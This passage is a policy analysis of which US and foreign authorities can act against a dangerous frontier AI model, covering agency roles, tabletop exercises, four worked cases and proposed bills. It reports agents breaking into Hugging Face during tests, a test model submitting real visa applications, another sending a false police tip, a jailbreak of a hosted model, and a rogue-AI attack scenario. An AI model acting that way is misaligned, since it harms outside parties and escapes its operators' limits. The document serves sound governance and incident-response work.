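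A bigger problem is that nobody is responsible for dealing with the developer of a dangerous model. The FBI deals with attackers, CISA with victims, and the intelligence agencies with the wider threat, but the main disputes in June were between officials and a developer.

Under the arrangement, two agencies could still have asked for a coordination group on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive told Bessent about the jailbreak. The group could have compared Amazon's finding with the government's own pre-release tests. No public account of the June order mentions such a group, and Commerce's letter had no interagency review.

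PPD-41 suits the Hugging Face breach better, because AI agents actually broke into a company's systems. Once Hugging Face alerted the FBI, the FBI was supposed to tell other relevant agencies. Those agencies probably would not have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible either. CAISI works with the main developers and might have thought to ask them, but it is not one of the lead agencies and did not exist when Obama signed the directive.

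Researchers had noticed that a plan was missing well before 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the government write plans for specific AI emergencies, decide in advance what would activate them, define each agency's responsibilities and hold regular drills. It also called for inspectors inside AI companies and a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control over an AI system should lead to an emergency response.

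The NSA's classified threshold only partly fills this gap. The public documents describe no emergency plan that takes effect when a model crosses it.

### Who claimed the lead in 2026

| Body | What it led | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Director | Much of the drafting of the June 2 order | Nothing directly |
| Treasury | The warning to banks and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Sanctions, and repairs by national banks |
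| Commerce | CAISI's testing and the June 12 letter | Export licences |
| NSA | The threshold for covered frontier models | Repairs to national security systems |
| CISA | Patching rules for civilian agencies | Repairs to civilian federal systems |
| Task force under Jay Clayton | Coordination, since October | Nothing known |

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was the most obvious person to coordinate the response. Congress created his office in 2021 to oversee how the executive branch responds to new cyber problems. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal jobs, reports in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the office led much of the drafting of the June order. But the office has only a few dozen staff, and some of those who worked on AI had recently left. Lawfare doubted that it was leading the response to Mythos.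 The White House order requires other agencies to consult Cairncross at nearly every step but does not put him in charge of any.

In practice, different departments took the lead as new problems came up. In April, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of major technology companies about the security of their models. Bessent also warned the banks, although the Treasury had done very little on AI policy a few months earlier. Under the June 2 order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the work on classified tests, but the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, questioned how much CISA could contribute after losing nearly all its senior career officials. The order gave Commerce only a consulting role and BIS none, yet Commerce took two models offline ten days later.

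A companion national security memorandum, NSPM-11, also gave the NSA's AI Security Center the task of helping willing companies protect their technology, including against distillation. OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian body to keep the job of evaluating models.

The NSC, which sits at the top of the PPD-41 arrangement, was less prominent. The June order mentions the national security adviser only once, as someone CISA should consult about its directives, and Horizon notes that the NSC's cyber staff were reportedly not central to drafting it. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had more influence. She joined meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and reportedly pushed for a voluntary framework. This may help explain why nobody appears to have used the PPD-41 groups in June.

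### The task force under Jay Clayton

Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The group's job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and Wiles. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the group would have.

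Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends around February 12, 2027. The group also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. David Sacks, who defended the June order, co-chairs those advisers, and several technology executives serve with him. They understand the industry well, but some have a financial interest in what the government decides.

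*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The leaders had already warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, and their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It could help a great deal, because no federal law requires these reports.

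Michael is an awkward choice to run it because he wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic. Anthropic may hesitate to tell him about a weakness the government could use against it. Moran's bill would reduce that hesitation by protecting developers that report problems.

A president cannot give a task force new powers over companies without a basis in law, but its leaders keep the powers of their own jobs. Ferguson's FTC can sue a company that deceives customers about its safeguards, though suing is slow. Kupor can help agencies hire experts. Clayton can coordinate intelligence on how adversaries are using a model. None of the four leaders works for Commerce, the Treasury or Homeland Security, the departments that took most of the visible action in 2026. The task force will therefore have to persuade those departments to act, or ask Trump or Wiles to instruct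 them.

The government's statements about encryption in December differed in tone, even though the task force was in place. A coordination group under PPD-41 would have been responsible for making such statements consistent.

### What the exercises tested and found

PPD-41 requires federal agencies to practise their response in exercises. In a typical tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an invented crisis, participants discuss what they would do, and the facilitator then reveals how the situation has changed.

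CISA held the federal government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents on June 13, 2024, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). More than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system. They worked through what information to share, with whom, and how to cooperate. CISA held a second exercise that September and used the lessons in a collaboration playbook, which it published in January 2025. The playbook helps companies voluntarily report AI-related incidents and flaws. It is less useful to a developer whose model is very good at finding flaws but who has no particular flaw to report.

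The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held in Washington on April 8, 2025. Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments such as China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading developer might have lost control of an AI system, followed by signs of foreign interference and vulnerable infrastructure. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. His impression is a little overstated, because PPD-41 would cover an attack on infrastructure, but it is more accurate for cases where a developer has lost control of a model.

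RAND, an American research organisation, ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, explain the design. In each two-hour session, participants played the NSC's Principals Committee, which brings together the president's top security officials. The scenario had two turns:

1. A huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible.
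2. A week later, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not prepare to confront China while cooperating closely with it, so they prioritized finding out who was behind the attack.

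They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted a way to shut down only the riskiest systems, a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and a response plan written before the crisis. Many pointed out that the people best able to analyse a model work for AI companies.

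RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, developed three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), published on July 1, reports the results. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a publicly funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor's open-weight model offered the same abilities with few safeguards, so influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

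The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold. They had to rely on the developer's own account of its model, and acting against the company meant admitting that the state had backed a dangerous product. They also did not know which of their countries' systems were most exposed. They found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings, and they found international negotiations too slow for a crisis.

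### Which findings 2026 bore out

The best-supported finding is that governments depend on developers for information. Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview before any government did, and OpenAI had the records showing its agents were inside Hugging Face. The exercises led participants to ask for independent testing, which would help but would not catch everything. For example, the US government tested Fable 5 before its release but still learned of the jailbreak from Amazon.

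The lack of an agreed threshold also mattered, because without one a government can act too hastily as well as too slowly. In the European sessions, the players debated instead of responding. In June, American officials acted within about a day of Bessent's call with Amazon's chief executive, and the argument about whether the danger justified acting came afterwards.

The American government was also much more willing to confront a leading domestic developer than the European players had been. The comparison is loose, because the fictional government had sponsored FlowGPT's developer, while Washington had not sponsored Anthropic and the Pentagon was already in a dispute with the company. France might find it harder to act against Mistral, its best-known AI developer.

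Attribution was difficult after the Hugging Face breach, as RAND's players would have expected, and OpenAI, rather than government analysts, identified the source. The agents had apparently left Hugging Face's systems by then, so attribution mattered mainly for preventing another attack, since only OpenAI could make its own tests safe. If the reported suspicion of Chinese access to Fable 5 influenced the June order, that fits RAND's finding that officials choose differently when they think China is involved.

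The exercises' findings about communication and allies were right. December's broad encryption warnings left European officials unsure how worried to be, and the US government apparently briefed some allies better than others. Bessent's April meeting with the largest banks was closer to the targeted advice the European players preferred.

Participants in RAND's exercise doubted that the government could coordinate a shutdown of dangerous systems. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours in June, but it controlled both models, whereas the agents in RAND's scenario had spread across the world. The scenario in the second turn of the European exercises also remains largely untested, because the main government interventions of 2026 involved models whose developers still held the weights.

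RAND's sessions also assumed that the NSC's top committee would meet and advise the president. The actual decisions in June involved Bessent, Lutnick and White House officials, without the interagency review that such a meeting would provide. Officials who had rehearsed the formal process would not necessarily have taken part in those decisions.

### What such exercises cannot show

The exercise groups were small and unrepresentative. RAND's four sessions had 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of them. One session had just one current or former official. RAND also looked for people whose work involved AI or national security, so a cabinet secretary who knew little about AI might react differently.

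An exercise's findings depend partly on the facts its designers invent. RAND's players cared a great deal about attribution in a scenario that didn't identify the attacker. The European officials discovered how hard open-weight models are to control after the designers had introduced one. These exercises are good evidence of what officials would ask for in a particular crisis, but weak evidence of how likely that crisis is or whether what they asked for would work. RAND plans to address part of this by rerunning the scenario with new tools for the players, such as a way to attribute the attack quickly. If the players' decisions improved, that would be better evidence that the government should pay for the tool.

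Players also usually take part without their departments' lawyers. They can recommend isolating a data centre without identifying a law that allows it, and they face no customer lawsuits afterwards. In June, the legal basis shaped the whole response, because export control made users' nationality matter and Anthropic could not check it.

When an exercise uses a fictional developer, the facilitator decides how that developer responds. In the real case, Anthropic asked for details and disputed the government's evidence. If an exercise had given a draft of the order to real government lawyers and a developer's engineers, they might have found the nationality problem in an afternoon.

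## Putting the authorities in order: four worked cases

Which authority acts first depends largely on where a model is when someone discovers its dangerous capability. The developer may still be testing it in private or may already be selling access to it. A foreign company may have published the weights, or the model may have broken into someone else's network by itself. Each case involves different officials with different powers and deadlines.

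### The main powers side by side

The table covers powers that exist in December 2026. Each speed is measured from when an official decides to act, which may be weeks after the danger appears.

| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | How fast it binds | Whom it reaches | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | A risk that an export will help foreign military intelligence | Commerce, through BIS | At once | The company that receives it | Stop use by Americans |
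| Sanctions under IEEPA | An emergency over a foreign threat | The president, then the Treasury | Hours or days | Dealings with a foreign interest | Close a purely domestic service |
| Section 706 | A proclaimed war or threat of war | The president | Hours | Wire facilities, perhaps including data centres | Respond to a test result |
| Covered frontier model designation | A classified level of cyber capability | The NSA director | It does not bind | Developers, as a label | Delay or restrict a model |
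| Emergency directive | A threat to federal networks | The homeland security secretary, through CISA | Hours | Civilian federal agencies | Make a company patch |
| Temporary bank order | Conduct that endangers a bank or its depositors | The bank's federal regulator | On delivery | One bank | Restrict the model |
| Transport security directive | A need for immediate protection | The TSA | At once | Pipelines, railways and aviation | Restrict the model |
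| California's incident rule | Certain harms, or a model that deceives its developer | The developer, at first | 24 hours or 15 days | Developers above a computing threshold | Cover a capability alone |
| EU interim measure | An urgent risk and an apparent breach of the AI Act | The European Commission | Days | Models on the EU market | Stop a model that complies |
| British emergency regulations | An emergency that is happening or about to happen | Ministers | Hours | People and companies in Britain | Switch off foreign servers |
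| Computer-crime law | Evidence of a crime | Prosecutors and judges | Days to years | People and companies | Charge a model |

The NSA's designation is the only American power here triggered by the capability itself, and it binds nobody. To use any of the others, officials have to show something more, such as a foreign connection, a threatened network or a crime.

The four cases below use the same invented model. On almost every attempt, it breaks into a common web-server program through flaws unknown to the program's makers. Banks, hospitals and government departments all run the program. The table for each case shows who could have learned of the capability, or become able to warn others or compel action, by a given time if people moved about as fast as they did in 2026.

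### Case 1: the model is still inside a US developer

The clock starts when the developer's testers confirm the result.

| By | First to know | First to warn | First to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | The developer | Nobody | Nobody |
| One day | CAISI or the NSA, if the developer tells them | The developer, to the program's makers | Nobody |
| Three days | CERT/CC and CISA, if they receive the flaws | CERT/CC, privately | CISA, over civilian federal agencies |
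| Thirty days | Possibly still only the developer | Possibly nobody | Commerce, over foreign employees' access to the weights, if it knows |

The developer has two things to report, the flaws and the existence of a model that will find more of them. If it only sends the flaws to the program's makers, they can fix the program, but officials won't know about the model. CISA can't say which program to patch if the developer tells officials only that the model is good at hacking.

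No federal law requires either report, which is the first gap. California's periodic summaries of internal risks might mention the capability, but the next one could be more than a month away. The Defense Production Act might let an official demand the test results, but the official would first have to suspect they existed.

The voluntary process in the White House order of June 2 might not have started by day thirty, because its timing depends on when the developer plans to release the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the process could also miss a danger if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

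The second gap is that no ordinary power lets an American authority stop a developer's American staff from using the model. Commerce could probably keep foreign employees away from the weights, but the developer could continue its work without those employees.

The June order against Anthropic may also have made developers less willing to report dangerous capabilities. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) warns of "governance by streetlight", in which officials restrict whatever they happen to see and miss what developers conceal. It argues that executives who find a dangerous capability might hesitate to tell an administration that acts unpredictably. The evidence since June is mildly reassuring, because OpenAI briefed officials on GPT-5.6 and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported the encryption weaknesses. But both are large companies that deal with the government constantly,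 and a smaller developer with one important model would have more to lose from a sudden order.

### Case 2: a hosted model's safeguards fail

Here the model is already on sale, and the clock starts when an outside researcher finds a jailbreak that unlocks the attack.

| By | First to know | First to warn | First to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | The researcher | The researcher, to the developer | No government, though the developer can block accounts |
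| One day | US officials, if somebody calls them | The researcher or the developer, to officials | Commerce, by letter |
| Three days | Allied governments, perhaps from the news | CISA and foreign CERTs | The European Commission, if it has evidence of a breach |
| Thirty days | The public | Sector regulators, to the firms they supervise | Commerce may already have lifted its order |

The June order shows that Commerce can act within a day of a phone call. But the researcher has no duty to make that call, and courts have not settled whether Commerce may treat a prompt as an export.

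By the third day, the US and EU restrictions could overlap. Commerce could bar foreigners from using the model while the Commission ordered it off the EU market, and each could set its own conditions for lifting its restriction. The developer could obey both by switching the model off, as Anthropic did in June, but satisfying only one authority might not allow it to bring the model back to Europe. Neither the US nor the EU has published a procedure for agreeing on the conditions.

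American officials also failed to coordinate among themselves. In June they gave Anthropic different accounts of what would bring Fable 5 back. They had already treated similar models inconsistently. *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) notes that the White House reportedly opposed giving Mythos to another 70 companies but did not object to OpenAI's wide release of GPT-5.5. AISI had found that GPT-5.5 might be better than Mythos at cyber tasks.

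An export-control letter still leaves a gap for Americans, because a developer that checks its users' nationality can obey the letter and keep serving an American criminal.

### Case 3: a foreign company publishes the weights

The clock starts when a Chinese company posts the model online.

| By | First to know | First to warn | First to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | The developer, if it tested for hacking | Nobody | Nobody |
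| One day | Testing institutes, security companies and attackers who download it | Independent testers | Nobody |
| Three days | National cyber agencies | CERTs | CISA, over civilian federal agencies |
| Thirty days | Most large operators | Sector regulators | The TSA or another sector regulator, over its own industry |

Something close to this case had already happened by the summer. CyberScoop reported in July that early research had found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, roughly as capable in cybersecurity as Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models. Aspen Digital counted six models from Chinese companies among the seven best open models as of early July.

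Officials might not recognise the danger on the day of publication. Uren describes how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, found some of the same bugs as Mythos by combining older commercial and open-weight models with software that organised their search. A model that scores modestly in an ordinary test may therefore do much better when experts use it, and officials may learn this only months later.

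Nobody can recall the weights, and one country cannot close this gap by passing a law, as it could in the first two cases. US officials were considering in August whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, according to a news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reproduced. Commerce's rules on foreign technology might let it stop American companies from offering such a model, but that usually takes months and would not affect a criminal who already has a copy.

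Repair is the main defence, so CISA and the software's makers matter more than Commerce. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the executive branch set priorities for repairs and urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences within months. Existing deadlines are of limited help because CISA's three-day patching rule and the EU's 24-hour warning both apply only after somebody has exploited a flaw. CISA could issue an emergency directive sooner, but a hospital or private water company would not have to obey it. The coordination failure here is that the government relies on CISA for repairs but has cut the agency's staff and given the Treasury the lead on the clearinghouse.

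Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that a government with no way to assess open models will ban them. Such a ban could stop an American company from publishing weights but would do nothing about a Chinese model that is already available. They want CAISI to prepare tests that assume attackers will remove the safeguards. In this case, officials could use those tests to learn on the first day how serious the problem was.

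### Case 4: an agent breaks into an outside system during a test

The model is an agent in the developer's test environment. The clock starts when it enters another company's server.

| By | First to know | First to warn | First to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Possibly nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| One day | The victim, if its defences notice | The victim, to the FBI or CISA | Nobody over the test |
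| Three days | The FBI and CISA, without knowing the source | CISA, to others that run the program | A judge, by warrant, if investigators find a lead |
| Thirty days | The developer, if it has checked its records | The developer, to the victim and officials | The European Commission, which can demand documents if the AI Act applies |

The victim may know about the break-in long before the developer does. OpenAI needed about a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach, and other accidents stayed hidden longer. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test model that could not load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic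 detected this in late September and the police learned of it in early October, so thirty days after the tip, nobody knew that an AI model had sent it.

Since October, developers have had federal advice on such accidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the term "control incident" for cases where an agent does something serious that nobody told it to do and that undermines its operator's limits on it. Hoefer points out that an incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the developer. An attack directed by a jailbreaker does not count, which separates this case from Case 2. Under the guidance, developers should keep evidence, shut down the activity, tell affected parties and notify the government.

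These practices are voluntary. The task force under Jay Clayton has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but no known law gives it the power to require that. California's 15-day rule would probably not apply to a break-in that injured nobody, unless the agent had also deceived its developer. The EU's voluntary code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so the first formal deadline an American company faces after an accident in the US might be the EU's.

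The gap is again that no American authority has a clear power to halt the developer's own test. Reporting also overlaps. If the victim were a bank, it might report to its regulator and the FBI, while the developer reported to NIST, the NSA, CISA, the task force and the Commission. None of these bodies has a clear duty to match the victim's report with the developer's, and after the Hugging Face breach nobody connected the two sides' information for days.

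### The deadlines on one clock

| Time | Deadline or event | What starts the clock | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California notice of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of an incident | In force |
| 24 hours | EU software makers' warning of an exploited flaw | Learning of the exploitation | In force |
| 36 hours | US banks' incident notice | The bank's own determination | In force |
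| 72 hours | New York incident report | Determination or reasonable belief | From January 1, 2027 |
| 72 hours | FRONTIER Act incident report | A critical safety incident | **Proposed** |
| 5 days | EU report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Learning that the model was involved | Voluntary code |
| 7 days | H.R. 9477 capability report | Knowledge or reasonable belief | **Proposed** |
| 15 days | Ordinary California incident report | Discovery of an incident | In force |
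| 15 days | AI Kill Switch Act incident report | Awareness of a covered incident | **Proposed** |
| 18 days | The June order against Fable 5 ends | Commerce's letter of June 12 | Past event |
| 30 days | Government access under the June 2 order ends, at the latest | The developer gives access | Voluntary |

A report can meet a short deadline and still come late, because most of these deadlines start running only when a company discovers or decides something. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic did not notice the tip for roughly two months. A 72-hour rule that started at detection would have saved a few days at most, while better monitoring would have saved much more time.

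Of the reporting deadlines in the table, only the one in H.R. 9477 would be triggered by the capability itself. In Case 1, the developer could keep using the model without triggering any of the others.

The June order began and ended within the time the voluntary review allows for studying one model. Commerce therefore needs a way to check an emergency claim much faster than a normal review, particularly if it stops the model before examining the evidence.

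### Proposals for a standing order of response

The fullest plan for deciding in advance who does what comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, recommend four changes that bear directly on the order of action:

- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, would define measurable signs that a model is approaching a dangerous level. Each sign would be linked to a response, such as tighter export controls or more spending on automated defence.
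- ODNI would become the central point for information about AI risks. It would combine its own intelligence with CAISI's reports from industry and pass warnings to CISA and other defenders.
- CAISI would negotiate access to models that companies use only internally, since its existing agreements appear to cover only models meant for release.
- A Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats would bring in outside experts, with security clearances already in place, once an incident crossed a set level of severity.

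In Case 1 the plan would let officials see the model earlier, but only if the developer agreed. In Case 2 the expert council could have checked within days whether weaker models matched what Amazon had found in Fable 5. In Case 3 the government might hear about the model before it was published, because the plan would also have ODNI track foreign developers' computing power and models. In Case 4 ODNI could match the victim's report with the developer's if it received both.

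The plan's weakness is that it would do much more to inform officials than to give them authority. The council could tell them that a model was dangerous, but they would still need a law that let them act. Putting an intelligence office at the centre could also slow warnings to hospitals and small utilities, whose staff rarely have security clearances, although Rosen and Covino ask for separate channels to industry. The government has moved partway towards the plan by choosing Clayton, who runs ODNI, to lead its task force.

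The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would give the government more power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state what would end it, and the secretary would bear the burden of justifying it at a hearing.

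| Proposal | Case 1: unreleased | Case 2: safeguards fail | Case 3: weights abroad | Case 4: escape in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *After Mythos* | Earlier knowledge, if the developer agrees | Faster expert check | Possible early warning | Matches reports, if they arrive |
| H.R. 9477, a bill | Report within 7 days | Report of a newly found capability | Little effect | Report, unless the testing exemption applies |
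| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Stop order, if the risk is imminent | Stop order, if the help is not otherwise public | Little effect | Report within 72 hours; stop order only for a catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | Nothing before an incident | Stop order after some incidents | Little effect | Testing exemption probably applies |

The FRONTIER Act would be the strongest of these proposals in Case 1, because it covers internal use and does not require an accident first. The developer could still argue that a well-guarded model poses no imminent risk. In Case 2, the question under the bill would be whether the model gave help that was "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's finding would not have met this standard, since weaker public models produced the same results, so the secretary would have needed better evidence than the public has seen.

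For Case 4, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if it doesn't cause the death or injury that California requires. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) interprets this as covering every model that escapes its test environment. That reading is reasonable, but the institute wants Congress to define "loss of control" more clearly.

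The bill would reduce overlap by making this power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still use an export-control letter if it gave a different reason, such as diversion to foreign spies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also finds several weaknesses in the process that leads from a warning to an order. Independent verifiers would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours, but only about five companies would have to hire them. Nothing would oblige the secretary to act on a referral, and the bill doesn't specify how Commerce should work with CISA and the FBI. Its new AI security office would have no subpoena power and, in the July text, no funding.

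Congress and California were considering further emergency powers in November. California's official recommendations included immediate shutdown orders, and three House members outlined a SAFE AI Act that would let the government stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that neither phrase specifies what evidence an official would need. If both proposals became law, Case 2 could lead to orders from California as well as the federal government and the EU. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but its summary does not list state shutdown powers among the rules it would override.

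Mandatory testing before release might prevent some of these emergencies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined one such proposal, under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not block its release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staff and tools. Even a well-staffed CAISI would do little in Case 3, and a test before release could come too late for Case 4.

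### The case for watching first

Uren argued in May that before imposing rigid rules, the government should measure how many zero-days each new model uncovers, how severe they are, whether software makers patch them, and what older and open-weight models can do. His main evidence is Provos's experiment. If experts can find the same bugs with older models, restricting a new model to a small approved group for 90 days may achieve little.

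The argument is strongest in Case 3, where officials cannot use restrictions to recall the weights and badly need to know which repairs are working. It would also have been good advice before the June order, because the government could have compared Fable 5 with other models. But Provos was an expert, while Mythos let people without security training produce a serious exploit overnight, so a delay may still keep the ability from less skilled attackers for a while.

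In Case 1, officials would also have nothing to watch unless the developer reported the model, so Uren's approach should start with a reporting rule. Officials would learn little about Case 4 by counting zero-days, because the danger there is that an agent ignores its limits. Leicht and Phillips-Robins share Uren's dislike of hasty licensing, but they want the government to use the time to hire experts and prepare tests. Their way of waiting is better because officials would have those experts and tests to use when the next model arrived.

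### Drawing the map for another country

Most countries have no frontier developer of their own, so a foreign company or an ally's intelligence agency will often know first. Someone drawing up the same map for such a country should ask:

- Does any developer have to tell this government about a dangerous capability, or only about harm that has already happened?
- If an ally learns first, which office here will it call, and may that office pass the warning to hospitals and power companies?
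- Can any authority restrict a hosted model whose servers are abroad, and would the order also cover the country's own citizens?
- Who can make operators disconnect or patch a product, and which important operators are free to ignore that authority?
- When does each legal deadline start, and who decides that it has started?
- If two authorities restrict the same model, who decides when it can return?
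- Which office would connect a victim's report of an attack with a foreign developer's report of an escaped agent?
- What will defenders use if another government switches off the model they depend on?
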